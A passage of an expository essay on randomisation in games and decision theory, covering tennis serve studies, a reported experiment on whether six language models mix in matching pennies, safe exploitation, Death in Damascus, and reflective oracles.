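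Both men and women failed the test of independence. *Nash at Wimbledon* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they changed direction too often and that women did so more than men. Higher-ranked men came closer to independence than lower-ranked men.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They add serves aimed at the receiver's body and let the chance of success depend on the score and the directions of the last two first serves, since a server may, for example, be more accurate when he repeats a serve. With these additions, they reject the hypothesis of equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They estimate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always choosing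 the best direction for the situation.

That estimate assumes that Djokovic would carry on as before, so it measures how much Nadal could gain before Djokovic adapted. It is also large partly because of tennis scoring, since a server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of service games to about 62%. The basic finding still seriously challenges the earlier studies, because win rates can be equal on average but unequal in particular situations. Anderson and colleagues also weaken the argument that servers depart from equilibrium because their serves aren't independent. If one serve affects the next one's chance of success, some dependence between serves is compatible with equilibrium.

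### Six language models

In 2001, Goeree and Holt had people play an asymmetric version of matching pennies, in which a larger prize for Row should change Column's odds but not Row's. When the prize was large, 96% of the people in Row's position chose the option that could win it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave the same kind of game to six language models, without paying out any money. The payoffs below are multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, with Row's first.

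| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. The equilibrium probabilities are 1/2 for Top and 1/k for Left. Three of the models have public weights: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Foster used the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their makers' commercial services.

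Each model played both roles, in a fresh conversation every time. The prompt described a single game against another participant and didn't mention randomising. Foster wrote 12 versions of the prompt, varying the letters that named the actions and the listing order. He collected 40 replies per version from each public-weight model and 10 from each of the others. In a second condition, he offered a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and left it to the model whether to call the tool and how to use the number.

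The table gives results for models that reasoned before answering. The first four columns are percentages for k = 8. The last two show how much more than the equilibrium payoff an informed opponent could win, averaged over all the games and both roles.

| | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Left, no tool | Left, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
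| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

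Without the tool, all six models went for the large prize at least 95% of the time, much like Goeree and Holt's subjects. The similarity may be partly due to descriptions of that experiment in the models' training data. Gemini's reasoning as Row mentioned Goeree or Holt 42% of the time when k was 4 and the base prize was $100.

When k was 2, the models in Row's position hardly mixed at all, although each chose Top about half the time, as equilibrium play would. In all 1,440 of its replies, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Half the prompts listed Top first, so it chose Top 50% of the time. An opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice. The other five models did nearly the same.

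The models often got the theory right. Of the 68 replies Foster read, all those from Gemma and Qwen gave the correct equilibrium odds and then a single action. One Gemma reply mentioned flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action isn't irrational in a single game, because both actions are equally good against an opponent playing the equilibrium odds. The problem is that other copies of the model pick the same action. Given the same prompt with k at 8, two copies of each model agreed in at least 90% of Row decisions.

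Haiku's play as Column is an exception. Its share of Left was fairly close to equilibrium, and its choices varied between replies to the same prompt. In the sampled replies, Haiku chose Right because Right had the larger equilibrium probability, or Left because the two players would earn more in total. An opponent who can't tell which argument will come up would see Haiku as mixing, although it never deliberately randomises. This resembles purification, with variation in the reasoning taking the place of private tastes.

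### Carrying out odds that someone else has chosen

Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent. The prompt told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and another the rest of the time. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the likelier letter after reasoning. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Allowing a model to reason made its choices less random. Raising the temperature, which controls how much a model's choice of words varies, made some answers given without reasoning more varied but never brought a model to the prescribed odds.

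In another version, each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier choices. With the odds at 50–50, five of the six models now chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which made each choice predictable from the last. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin splits evenly in about a quarter of sequences of ten flips. People also switch too often, but the tennis players departed from randomness far less than the models did.

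The random-number tool almost entirely solved this problem. All six models used it in at least 99.5% of these decisions. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomising would produce in samples of this size.

In the game, the tool was optional and helped only the models that used it. Gemma called it in 98% of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. Gemini's use fell from 100% at k = 2 to 38% at k = 8. Haiku used it almost every time and played close to equilibrium. Nemotron also used it in most decisions but randomised with the wrong odds, playing Left far too often as Column.

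To estimate what an opponent could win, Foster picked the best single reply to half of a model's answers to each prompt and scored it against the other half. For example, if Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium 1.5, a gain of a third. With the tool, the estimated gains against Haiku and Luna weren't statistically distinguishable from zero. For Luna this may only reflect the smaller sample. The estimate for Luna was 3.7%, almost the same as the 3.9% for Qwen, which was clearly above zero because Foster had four times as many answers from Qwen.

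Other recent studies also found that language models randomise poorly. As Foster summarises them, Silva (2025) found that models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that models in matching pennies chose the same action nearly every time. When Yang and Zhang (2025) and Jang and colleagues (2026) asked models to sample from a stated distribution, the models mostly gave its most likely value.

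### Exploiting a bias that may be bait

These results suggest that a player will often face an opponent whose odds are wrong. Suppose that in ordinary matching pennies a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and Column shows heads 60% of the time. Row wins half her games if she mixes evenly and 60% if she always shows heads, a gain of 0.1 per game.

Column may be faking the bias. If he switches to tails, a Row who always shows heads wins nothing, which is 0.5 less per game than she would average by mixing evenly. Exploiting the bias is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he has switched is less than 1 in 6. A more cautious response doesn't improve the ratio of gain to loss. If she shows heads three times in four, she gains 0.05 when the bias is real and loses 0.25 when he switches.

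Column loses nothing by setting this trap, because he wins half the games whatever he does as long as Row mixes evenly. He can show 60% heads until she is convinced, which might take about 100 games, since a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only 3% of the time. Suppose she then shows heads every time and he immediately switches to tails. She might give up after five tails in a row, which would have a probability of only 1% if he were still showing heads 60% of the time. By then she would be 2.5 wins behind where even mixing would have left her, and she would need 25 games of successful exploitation to make up the difference.

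A fake bias makes sense only for someone who expects to play again. Foster's models each chose in a fresh conversation about a single game, so their biases were almost certainly real. Tennis rivals can meet for years and adapt to each other even if neither fakes a bias. Anderson and colleagues calculate best-response strategies for servers but advise professionals against using them, because receivers would eventually learn them. They also calculate mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still raise the server's chances.

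### Restricted Nash responses

In 2007, Johanson and colleagues proposed a general way to balance these risks. Row starts with a model of her opponent, here that Column plays heads 60% of the time, and a number p for how far she trusts it. She then imagines a modified game in which Column must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however he likes. Her equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

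In matching pennies, Row's best strategy changes abruptly when p is 5/6. Below that, a free Column can show enough extra tails to bring the overall frequency of heads down to 50%, so Row should mix evenly. Above it, heads remains more likely than tails even if Column shows tails whenever he is free, so Row should always show heads. This is the same threshold as the earlier 1 in 6, since 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. Larger games such as poker allow many intermediate responses. Johanson and colleagues found that their poker strategies could exploit a suspected weakness while being much less vulnerable than a best response if the suspicion was wrong.

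### Safe exploitation

A restricted Nash response with p above zero can still earn less than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm asked when a player can exploit an opponent in a repeated zero-sum game without this risk to her expected total. They concluded that she may risk only what her opponent's mistakes have already given her. They call such a mistake a gift and define it as an action that earns the opponent less than he could have earned against her equilibrium strategy.

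Matching pennies has no gifts. If Column shows heads 60% of the time while Row mixes evenly, Column loses nothing on average, so Row has no gains to risk on exploiting the bias. Her only safe strategy is to keep mixing evenly, however obvious the bias is.

Now suppose Column has a third option, to concede the game and let Row have 0.75 for certain. The value is still 0.5, so each time he concedes, she gets a surplus of 0.25 over what she could guarantee. She can risk that surplus in the next game by showing heads with probability 3/4. If he shows tails, her expected payoff is 0.25, which brings her expected total for the two games to 1, the same as even mixing guarantees. If he shows heads, her expected payoff is 0.75, her surplus grows to 0.5, and she can show heads for certain in the game after that.

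Row must count expected winnings, not actual ones. If she mixes evenly and wins five games in a row, she has been lucky, and Column has not given her any expected winnings. If she risked what she won in those games, her expected total could fall below the guarantee.

The same limit applies to the tennis example. Against a server who uses the equilibrium odds, leaning left and leaning right are equally good for the receiver, so he loses nothing by leaning one way too often. To exploit this habit, the server must depart from those odds and accept some risk that the receiver will change.

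## Death in Damascus: choosing against a predictor

A tennis receiver can learn a server's habits from past serves but still has to guess at the next one. Decision theorists have studied an opponent who nearly always knows in advance what a person will choose. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took their example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus, because Death knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Versions of the story go back at least to the ninth century, according to Armendt (2019) in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*.

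In Gibbard and Harper's case, Death follows an appointment book that names a city for the next day. A man dies if he is in that city and lives if he isn't. The entry was written weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of where he will be. He knows all this. Suppose the prediction is 99% accurate whichever city he chooses, and he values survival at $1,000 and death at $0.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
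|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 |

These are the payoffs of matching pennies, with Death trying to match and the man trying not to.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the man should go by his beliefs about where Death will be, since nothing he does now can change the book. If he thinks Death will be in Damascus with probability p, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and leaving is worth $1,000 × p. If he decides to stay, he has strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, so p is 0.99. Staying is then worth $10 and leaving is worth $990, so he should leave. But once he decides to leave, p falls to 0.01 and the values swap. Philosophers call this decision instability, because each city looks worse than the other as soon as he settles on it.

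### Ratifiable acts and mixed acts

Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that knowing one will make it gives no reason to prefer another. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey wanted to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about something it can't affect. In Death in Damascus the requirement seems to make things worse, because neither city is ratifiable.

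Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the man has other options, and uses their causal expected values to judge whether they are ratifiable. If the man lets a fair coin decide, and Death can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land, Death has no reason to favour either city. Then p is 1/2, and staying, leaving and tossing the coin are all worth $500, so tossing the coin is ratifiable, though only weakly. Tossing a coin that keeps him in Damascus 60% of the time is not ratifiable, because he should then expect Death in Damascus and would do better to leave for certain.

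Harper thinks the man should pick the best of his ratifiable options, even if another option currently looks better. Without mixed acts, this rule can be absurd. In an example from Skyrms, a very good predictor has hidden money under three shells, and the player keeps whatever is under the shell she picks.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
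| Pick shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Pick shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

The only ratifiable shell is the first, which pays ten cents. But if the player picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and believes that the predictor foresaw them with those same probabilities, both shells are worth about $73 on average. This mixture is therefore also ratifiable, and it is a much better choice.

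Mixed acts have their own problems. Joyce (2009) pointed out in a talk that people can often go back on a decision to follow a random device. Someone whose coin toss selects Aleppo can still stay in Damascus. And if no option, pure or mixed, is ratifiable, Harper accepts that CDT makes no recommendation.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Skyrms also developed a model of how a follower of CDT might reason through such a problem, and Arntzenius and Joyce both used it in their solutions. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) work through a version in which going to Aleppo costs $1 and Death is never wrong. The man begins 90% sure that he will stay. At that point staying is worth $100 and leaving $899, so he becomes more inclined to leave. This inclination is evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes leaving less attractive, so he revises his beliefs again.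 He stops when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, because the two cities then look equally good.

Armendt argues that the man should not leave as soon as leaving looks better, because a rational choice should rest on everything he believes when he makes it. If he notices that he is about to leave, he has learned something about where Death will be.

The resulting probability is a belief, and it may differ from the best bias for a coin. In one of Harper's variants, staying lets the man visit his mother, which adds $50 on the present scale. Harper says that he would still get stuck at one half, but by the same calculation as before, the cities tie when p is 0.525, since 1,050 − 525 = 525. A fair coin is still his maximin strategy and guarantees him $525 on average. Likewise, in matching pennies with unequal prizes, the odds that protected Row differed from the beliefs that made her indifferent.

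Philosophers disagree about what the man should do once he reaches the tie. Harper thinks the man has turned himself into a chance device, and that if he now acts on a whim, he carries out the mixed strategy without a coin. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits him to go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells him only what to believe. Joyce accepts in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012) that someone can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret, provided that her beliefs reflect all the evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

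### What EDT and FDT advise

Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids instability because it evaluates each act on the assumption that the man performs it. If he stays, Death is in Damascus with probability 0.99, so staying is worth $10. Leaving is also worth $10, so EDT permits either. If leaving costs $1, he stays.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same advice for a different reason. Death's prediction depends on how the man decides, so the man should suppose that if his decision procedure selected Aleppo, Death would be in Aleppo too. He will probably die in either city, so he keeps his dollar. A follower of CDT who acts on the tie would pay the dollar about half the time and still die. Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT is incomplete, because nobody has a full theory of what would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output, or of how similar two procedures must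 be for one to depend on the other.

Harper argues that EDT goes wrong in ordinary games, and gives this one, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Row: Down | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Down is better for Row whatever Column does. But if she is certain that Column has chosen the best response to whatever she plays, Up is worth 3 and Down 2 according to EDT, so she plays Up. Harper considers this a mistake, because the players choose independently and she could have had 10 by playing Down against Left. A defender of EDT can reply that if her certainty is justified, people who play Up get more than people who play Down. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes one box there.

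### A coin that Death can't foresee

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed described a case in which the man would clearly benefit from acting at random. A merchant offers to sell him, for $1, the result of a fair coin toss, which will decide where he goes. Death can predict whether he will buy it, but not how the coin will land. If the man doesn't buy it, Death predicts where he will go as accurately as before.

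A follower of CDT never pays for the coin. Whatever he believes about the appointment book, the two cities are worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and $1,000 × p. These values add up to $1,000, so at least one city is worth $500 or more. The coin sends him to each city half the time, so it is worth half their sum minus its $1 price, or $499. No value of p makes the coin the best option, so further deliberation can't lead him to buy it.

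A follower of EDT buys the coin. Choosing a city himself is strong evidence that Death has foreseen his choice, so either city is worth only $10 to him, and he would pay up to $490 to have the coin decide. A follower of FDT also buys it. Of 1,000 people who chose a city themselves, about ten would survive, compared with about 500 of 1,000 who bought the coin.

This comparison is harder for defenders of CDT to dismiss than the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem pays more whatever the predictor has done, but going to either city is worse than tossing the coin if Death is there.

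### How causal theorists reply

Lu asks in *On Dicing with Death* why the man should pay for something he can do free. If Harper is right that the man can turn himself into a chance device, or if he has a penny of his own, CDT is right that he should refuse the merchant's price. Ahmed's case therefore depends on Death being able to foresee how the man breaks a tie but not how the merchant's coin lands. Schwarz (2017) goes through the four combinations in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. The table gives his results on the scale used here, assuming Death is never wrong about what he can foresee.

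| What Death can foresee | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only how the tie breaks | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

By this count, EDT does better only in the third case, which is Ahmed's. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided there. If the man knows that Death has foreseen how he will break the tie, staying undecided means certain death, so any definite choice looks better. But no definite choice is stable either. Choosing either city gives him a reason to prefer the other, and if he is sure he will buy the coin, he gives each city a 50% chance of being safe, so going straight to Aleppo saves him $1.

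Schwarz finds this result awkward but defensible. He imagines that the man must give up both arms to buy the coin. If the man is sure he will do so, he can see that going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and lets him keep his arms. Schwarz concludes that no option may be rational, though he allows that buying the coin is the best of the unstable ones. However, the man can expect a 50% chance of survival in Aleppo only while he is sure he will buy the coin. If he goes straight to Aleppo instead, he becomes one of the people whom Death nearly always catches.

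Lu offers a different explanation of why buying the coin seems right. In Lu's example, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and a gadget randomises the direction of a kick but leaves the kicker with a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements up to the last moment, the kicker should use the gadget. CDT implies this too, because the gadget makes the movements useless to the goalkeeper. If the goalkeeper instead makes his prediction when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget does nothing except leave a scar. Lu thinks people who want to buy Ahmed's coin are confusing the two situations.

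The second goalkeeper's record needs an explanation, though. If he saves 99% of ordinary penalties but only half of those taken with the gadget, the kicker has an obvious reason to use it, no matter when the goalkeeper made his prediction. Lu suspects that no such record is possible. Death might simulate the man's deliberation, but the simulation would only get as far as the tie, and the man's choice after that looks random even to him.

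A choice can look random to the person who makes it and still be predictable to someone else. Levinstein and Soares therefore suppose that any coin the man tosses in his head is pseudo-random, so that he can't detect a pattern in the results but Death can predict them. A computer program that breaks ties by a fixed rule is predictable to anyone who has its code. Lu concedes that followers of CDT will do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and the man has no free way to randomise, but he blames the situation instead of the theory.

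### The adversarial offer

Someone who meets Death has no safe option. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who could walk away but loses money on average because she follows CDT. A seller offers her two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. The seller's predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer cannot make an unpredictable choice.

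Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. Each box contains $3 unless the seller predicted she would buy it, so the first contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. CDT values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so a buyer who follows CDT buys a box. But the seller predicts her purchase correctly 75% of the time, whichever box she buys, so her average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Skyrms's kind of deliberation doesn't protect her, because CDT favours buying one of the boxes whatever she believes about the prediction. A buyer who follows EDT or FDT buys nothing.

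The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.055 on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

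In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday and, like an outside observer, expects to lose $0.25 on it. The buyer therefore pays the $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A causal theorist can answer that choices made at different times may reasonably conflict. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both, because she can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. She would avoid the certain loss if she could follow on Tuesday the plan she would have chosen on Monday, but this wouldn't help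 when there is only one decision to make.

They find another modification more promising. The buyer could consider several probability assignments, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst expected result. She would then buy nothing from this seller, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The rule allows her to refuse both of two bets even when at least one of them must win, which is usually considered a fault, but here refusing both saves her money.

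### If the buyer can randomise

If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, she can let it choose a box. The seller always fills at least one box, so she finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. Choosing by coin is also her only ratifiable option. If she knew that she would buy nothing, she would expect both boxes to be full and want to buy one.

Ordinary CDT permits her to use the coin only if the boxes look equally good, and even then doesn't require it. She could just as well break ties alphabetically, and the seller could predict that. So this solution needs an extra rule, such as Harper's, that she must choose a ratifiable option.

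The seller can respond by penalising randomisers. Nozick does this in a footnote to his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by something like a coin toss. Armendt mentions a similar version of Death in Damascus by Weirich, in which Death abandons his appointment book if the man randomises and finds him wherever he is. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that the decision to consult a coin may be as predictable as any other, even if the result isn't.

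Suppose the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that the buyer will randomise. The buyer then has no ratifiable option, since a buyer who knows she will randomise would do better to buy nothing. Whether CDT still costs her money depends on her beliefs. If she thinks the seller expects her to randomise, she will assume the boxes are empty and keep her dollar.

A seller who can watch the buyer avoids this problem by filling the boxes as in the original offer and emptying them only if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so a buyer who follows CDT won't do it, and the argument for buying one of the boxes outright applies again. The buyer loses $0.25 on average, even though she has an unpredictable coin she could toss.

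### Is the penalty fair?

Any decision theory does badly against someone who punishes people for using it. Lu makes this point about a demon who attacks anyone who deliberates as a causal decision theorist, and Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that such cases prove nothing. Their seller instead empties the boxes for anyone who tosses a coin, whatever theory that person follows, and anyone can avoid a loss by refusing to buy.

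Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's predictor as fair because she responds only to the act she expects. Whether the seller's penalty passes this test depends on what counts as an act. If the only acts are buying the first box, buying the second and buying nothing, the seller is punishing a method of choosing rather than an act. But Harper and other defenders of ratifiability treat tossing a coin as a separate option. If they rely on that option to rescue CDT, they can hardly object when the seller responds to it like any other.

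In a case from Schwarz, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is watching the man and will kill him at once if he becomes unsure what he will do. Schwarz thinks the man should probably commit himself to a city, although neither choice is ratifiable. The sister is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because she punishes a state of mind before the man has done anything. But Schwarz uses her only to make a point about how to build an ideal agent, which he wants decision theory to tell us. An agent built to deliberate until the options tie would be killed in this case.

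Armendt considers a ban or penalty on mixed acts an artificial restriction on the man's options, but he also warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. The restriction may well be artificial for people, who can usually find a coin to flip. It is more natural for a program that has no source of random numbers, or for someone whose opponent can see how she is choosing.

### Gibbard's smoker

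All these cases involve a predictor, but Gibbard argues that the same difficulty arises with no other agent present, and so outside game theory. In his example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene. The gene also makes people reckless in this kind of choice, so the greater the chance a woman gives herself of smoking, the more likely she is to have the gene.

Suppose, for example, that smoking gives her pleasure worth 10, that cancer is worth −100 to her, and that smoking always causes cancer in people with the gene. If she has the gene with probability g, smoking is worth 10 − 100g and not smoking is worth 0. Suppose also that g equals the probability of smoking that she adopts. If she adopts 5%, smoking is worth 5, so she would do better to smoke for certain. If she adopts 20%, smoking is worth −10, so she would do better not to smoke at all. The two options are equally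 good only at 10%, and then every mixture of them is just as good. Matching pennies has the same pattern, although the gene is neither an opponent nor a predictor.

Gibbard concludes that the important division in decision theory is between acts that are evidence about features of one's surroundings they can't affect and acts that aren't, rather than between games against rational agents and games against nature. Choosing a city, buying a box and smoking are evidence of this kind. So is a move in an ordinary game, if the opponent has worked out what a rational player would do.

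Gibbard suspects that the smoker's problem is harder. A player like Jane can keep her opponent guessing if rationality permits her several choices. Having several permitted choices doesn't help the smoker, because the gene is linked to what she actually does. The only way out he sees is that there may be no ideally rational thing for her to do. Death is in this respect more like the gene than like an opponent in matching pennies, since his appointment book is also linked to what the man actually does.

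## Two agents that each try to predict the other

Death can predict the man in Damascus, but the man can't work out which city is in Death's appointment book. If he could, he would go to the other city. In the 1960s, philosophers began to debate what happens when each side can repeat the other's calculations.

### The avoider and the predictor

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a woman who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between her options. If she chooses at random among n options, the predictor is right with probability 1/n. Scriven thinks she can do better if she knows everything the predictor knows about her, because she can then repeat his calculation and choose something he didn't predict. This surprises him every time, which is worth u/n more to her than choosing at random if she values a surprise at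 u.

Scriven concludes that the predictor's information can't give him a correct prediction. Suppose the information implied that she would turn her head left. She would work this out and turn right, so the prediction would be false. Learning more about her doesn't help the predictor, as long as she learns it too and has time to calculate before she must choose. Scriven doesn't infer that her choice has no cause, since an observer could still explain it afterwards. He also thinks it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way.

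Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, agree that the predictor can't escape by reversing his prediction at the last moment, because the avoider will duplicate whatever prediction he ends up with. But they point out that the argument tacitly assumes both people can do enough calculation to finish. How much each needs to do depends on how much the other does. Suppose each works by running through the other's calculation, which takes a second longer than the calculation itself. If the avoider calculates for 10 seconds, the predictor needs 11. The avoider then needs 12 seconds to duplicate those 11, and so on, so no pair of times is long enough for both.

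If only the predictor finishes his calculation, his prediction is correct, but if he doesn't finish, he has to guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be an avoider he can't predict. Scriven needs an avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. She would have to be able to postpone her choice for as long as her calculation took. But if an avoider can have unlimited time, so can a predictor, and then neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. On their account, Scriven has shown only that the outcome depends on who can calculate more before the deadline.

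### Two robots that can read each other's programs

Gibbard applies this argument to ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Each player jumps on one foot. One tries to match her opponent's foot, and her opponent tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, that can read each other's programs. If Amma could predict Akua in time, she would match her. If Akua could predict Amma in time, she would avoid the match. These can't both happen, so at least one robot fails to predict the other, even though neither can hide anything. A more powerful program could predict them both. Gibbard concludes that no program is ideally powerful, because there is always a more powerful one.

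This argument covers only robots that can't randomise. Suppose instead that each robot tosses a fair coin to choose a foot. Amma reads Akua's program and predicts that Akua will use her left foot with probability 1/2, and Akua predicts the same about Amma. Both predictions are right, and neither robot has a reason to change its program. The coin removes the contradiction because each robot now predicts the other's probabilities, not how the other's coin will land.

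Scriven says that an avoider can also falsify predictions about frequencies. If the predictor expects her to turn left 70% of the time, she can do so 30% of the time. Reversing the odds this way fails only if he expects 50%, because she then still turns left 50% of the time.

A robot without a coin can use a pseudo-random generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a starting number, or seed. Anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce those numbers. If both robots can read everything, including the seeds, they are deterministic again and the contradiction returns. If each keeps its seed hidden, neither can do better than assign a probability of 1/2 to each foot. Because the puzzle about exact odds remains, Gibbard suggests that this solution may be too good to be true.

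### Reflective oracles

The coin works for Amma and Akua because someone has already set it to the right odds. It is harder to see how two programs could arrive at those odds by reasoning about each other. If each starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult on questions it may be unable to answer by itself. The best-known kind of oracle tells a program whether an ordinary program will ever stop, but it doesn't help here because it can't in general predict programs that consult the same oracle.

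A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. Let M be a program that may toss coins and consult the oracle, and that always stops with an output of 0 or 1. Write P(M) for the probability that the output is 1. The oracle receives M and a fraction t, and answers whether P(M) is greater than t, subject to these rules:

- If P(M) > t, it always answers yes.
- If P(M) < t, it always answers no.
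- If P(M) = t, it may answer either way, with any probabilities.

Each answer is independent of all the others, even when the question is the same.

The freedom to randomise in a tie prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle usually said yes, the program would usually output 0, and the rules would require the oracle to always say no. If the oracle usually said no, the rules would require it to always say yes. It must therefore say yes exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such programs at once.

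In matching pennies, let Row show heads with probability p and Column with probability q. Row uses an auxiliary program, E, that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2.

She asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, which is true exactly when heads is the better choice, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Column does the same with an auxiliary program of his own. Neither player gets stuck in a loop, because E can run the opponent's program, which stops after one question to the oracle.

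Heads is worth q to Row and tails is worth 1 − q, so her E outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. Heads is worth 1 − p to Column and tails is worth p, so his outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. If q were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make Row always show heads and Column always show tails, so q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, Row would always show tails and Column would always show heads, so q would be 1. Therefore q must be 1/2. Then p must also be 1/2, since any other value would make q either 0 or 1. The oracle has to answer both players at random with even odds, which gives the Nash equilibrium.

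If Row's prize for matching on heads is nine times as large, we rescale her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and the same steps give p = 1/2 and q = 1/10. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' odds form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows the rules on the players' questions. They also show that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the common-interest version of Pick a Hand, for example, different oracles would lead to different equilibria, and the players coordinate because they share an oracle.

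Row still has no reason of her own to prefer odds of one half, but the oracle supplies them. Her draw stays private because Column can ask the oracle the same question but gets an independent answer. He can therefore learn her odds, but not which side she will show.

### A grain of truth

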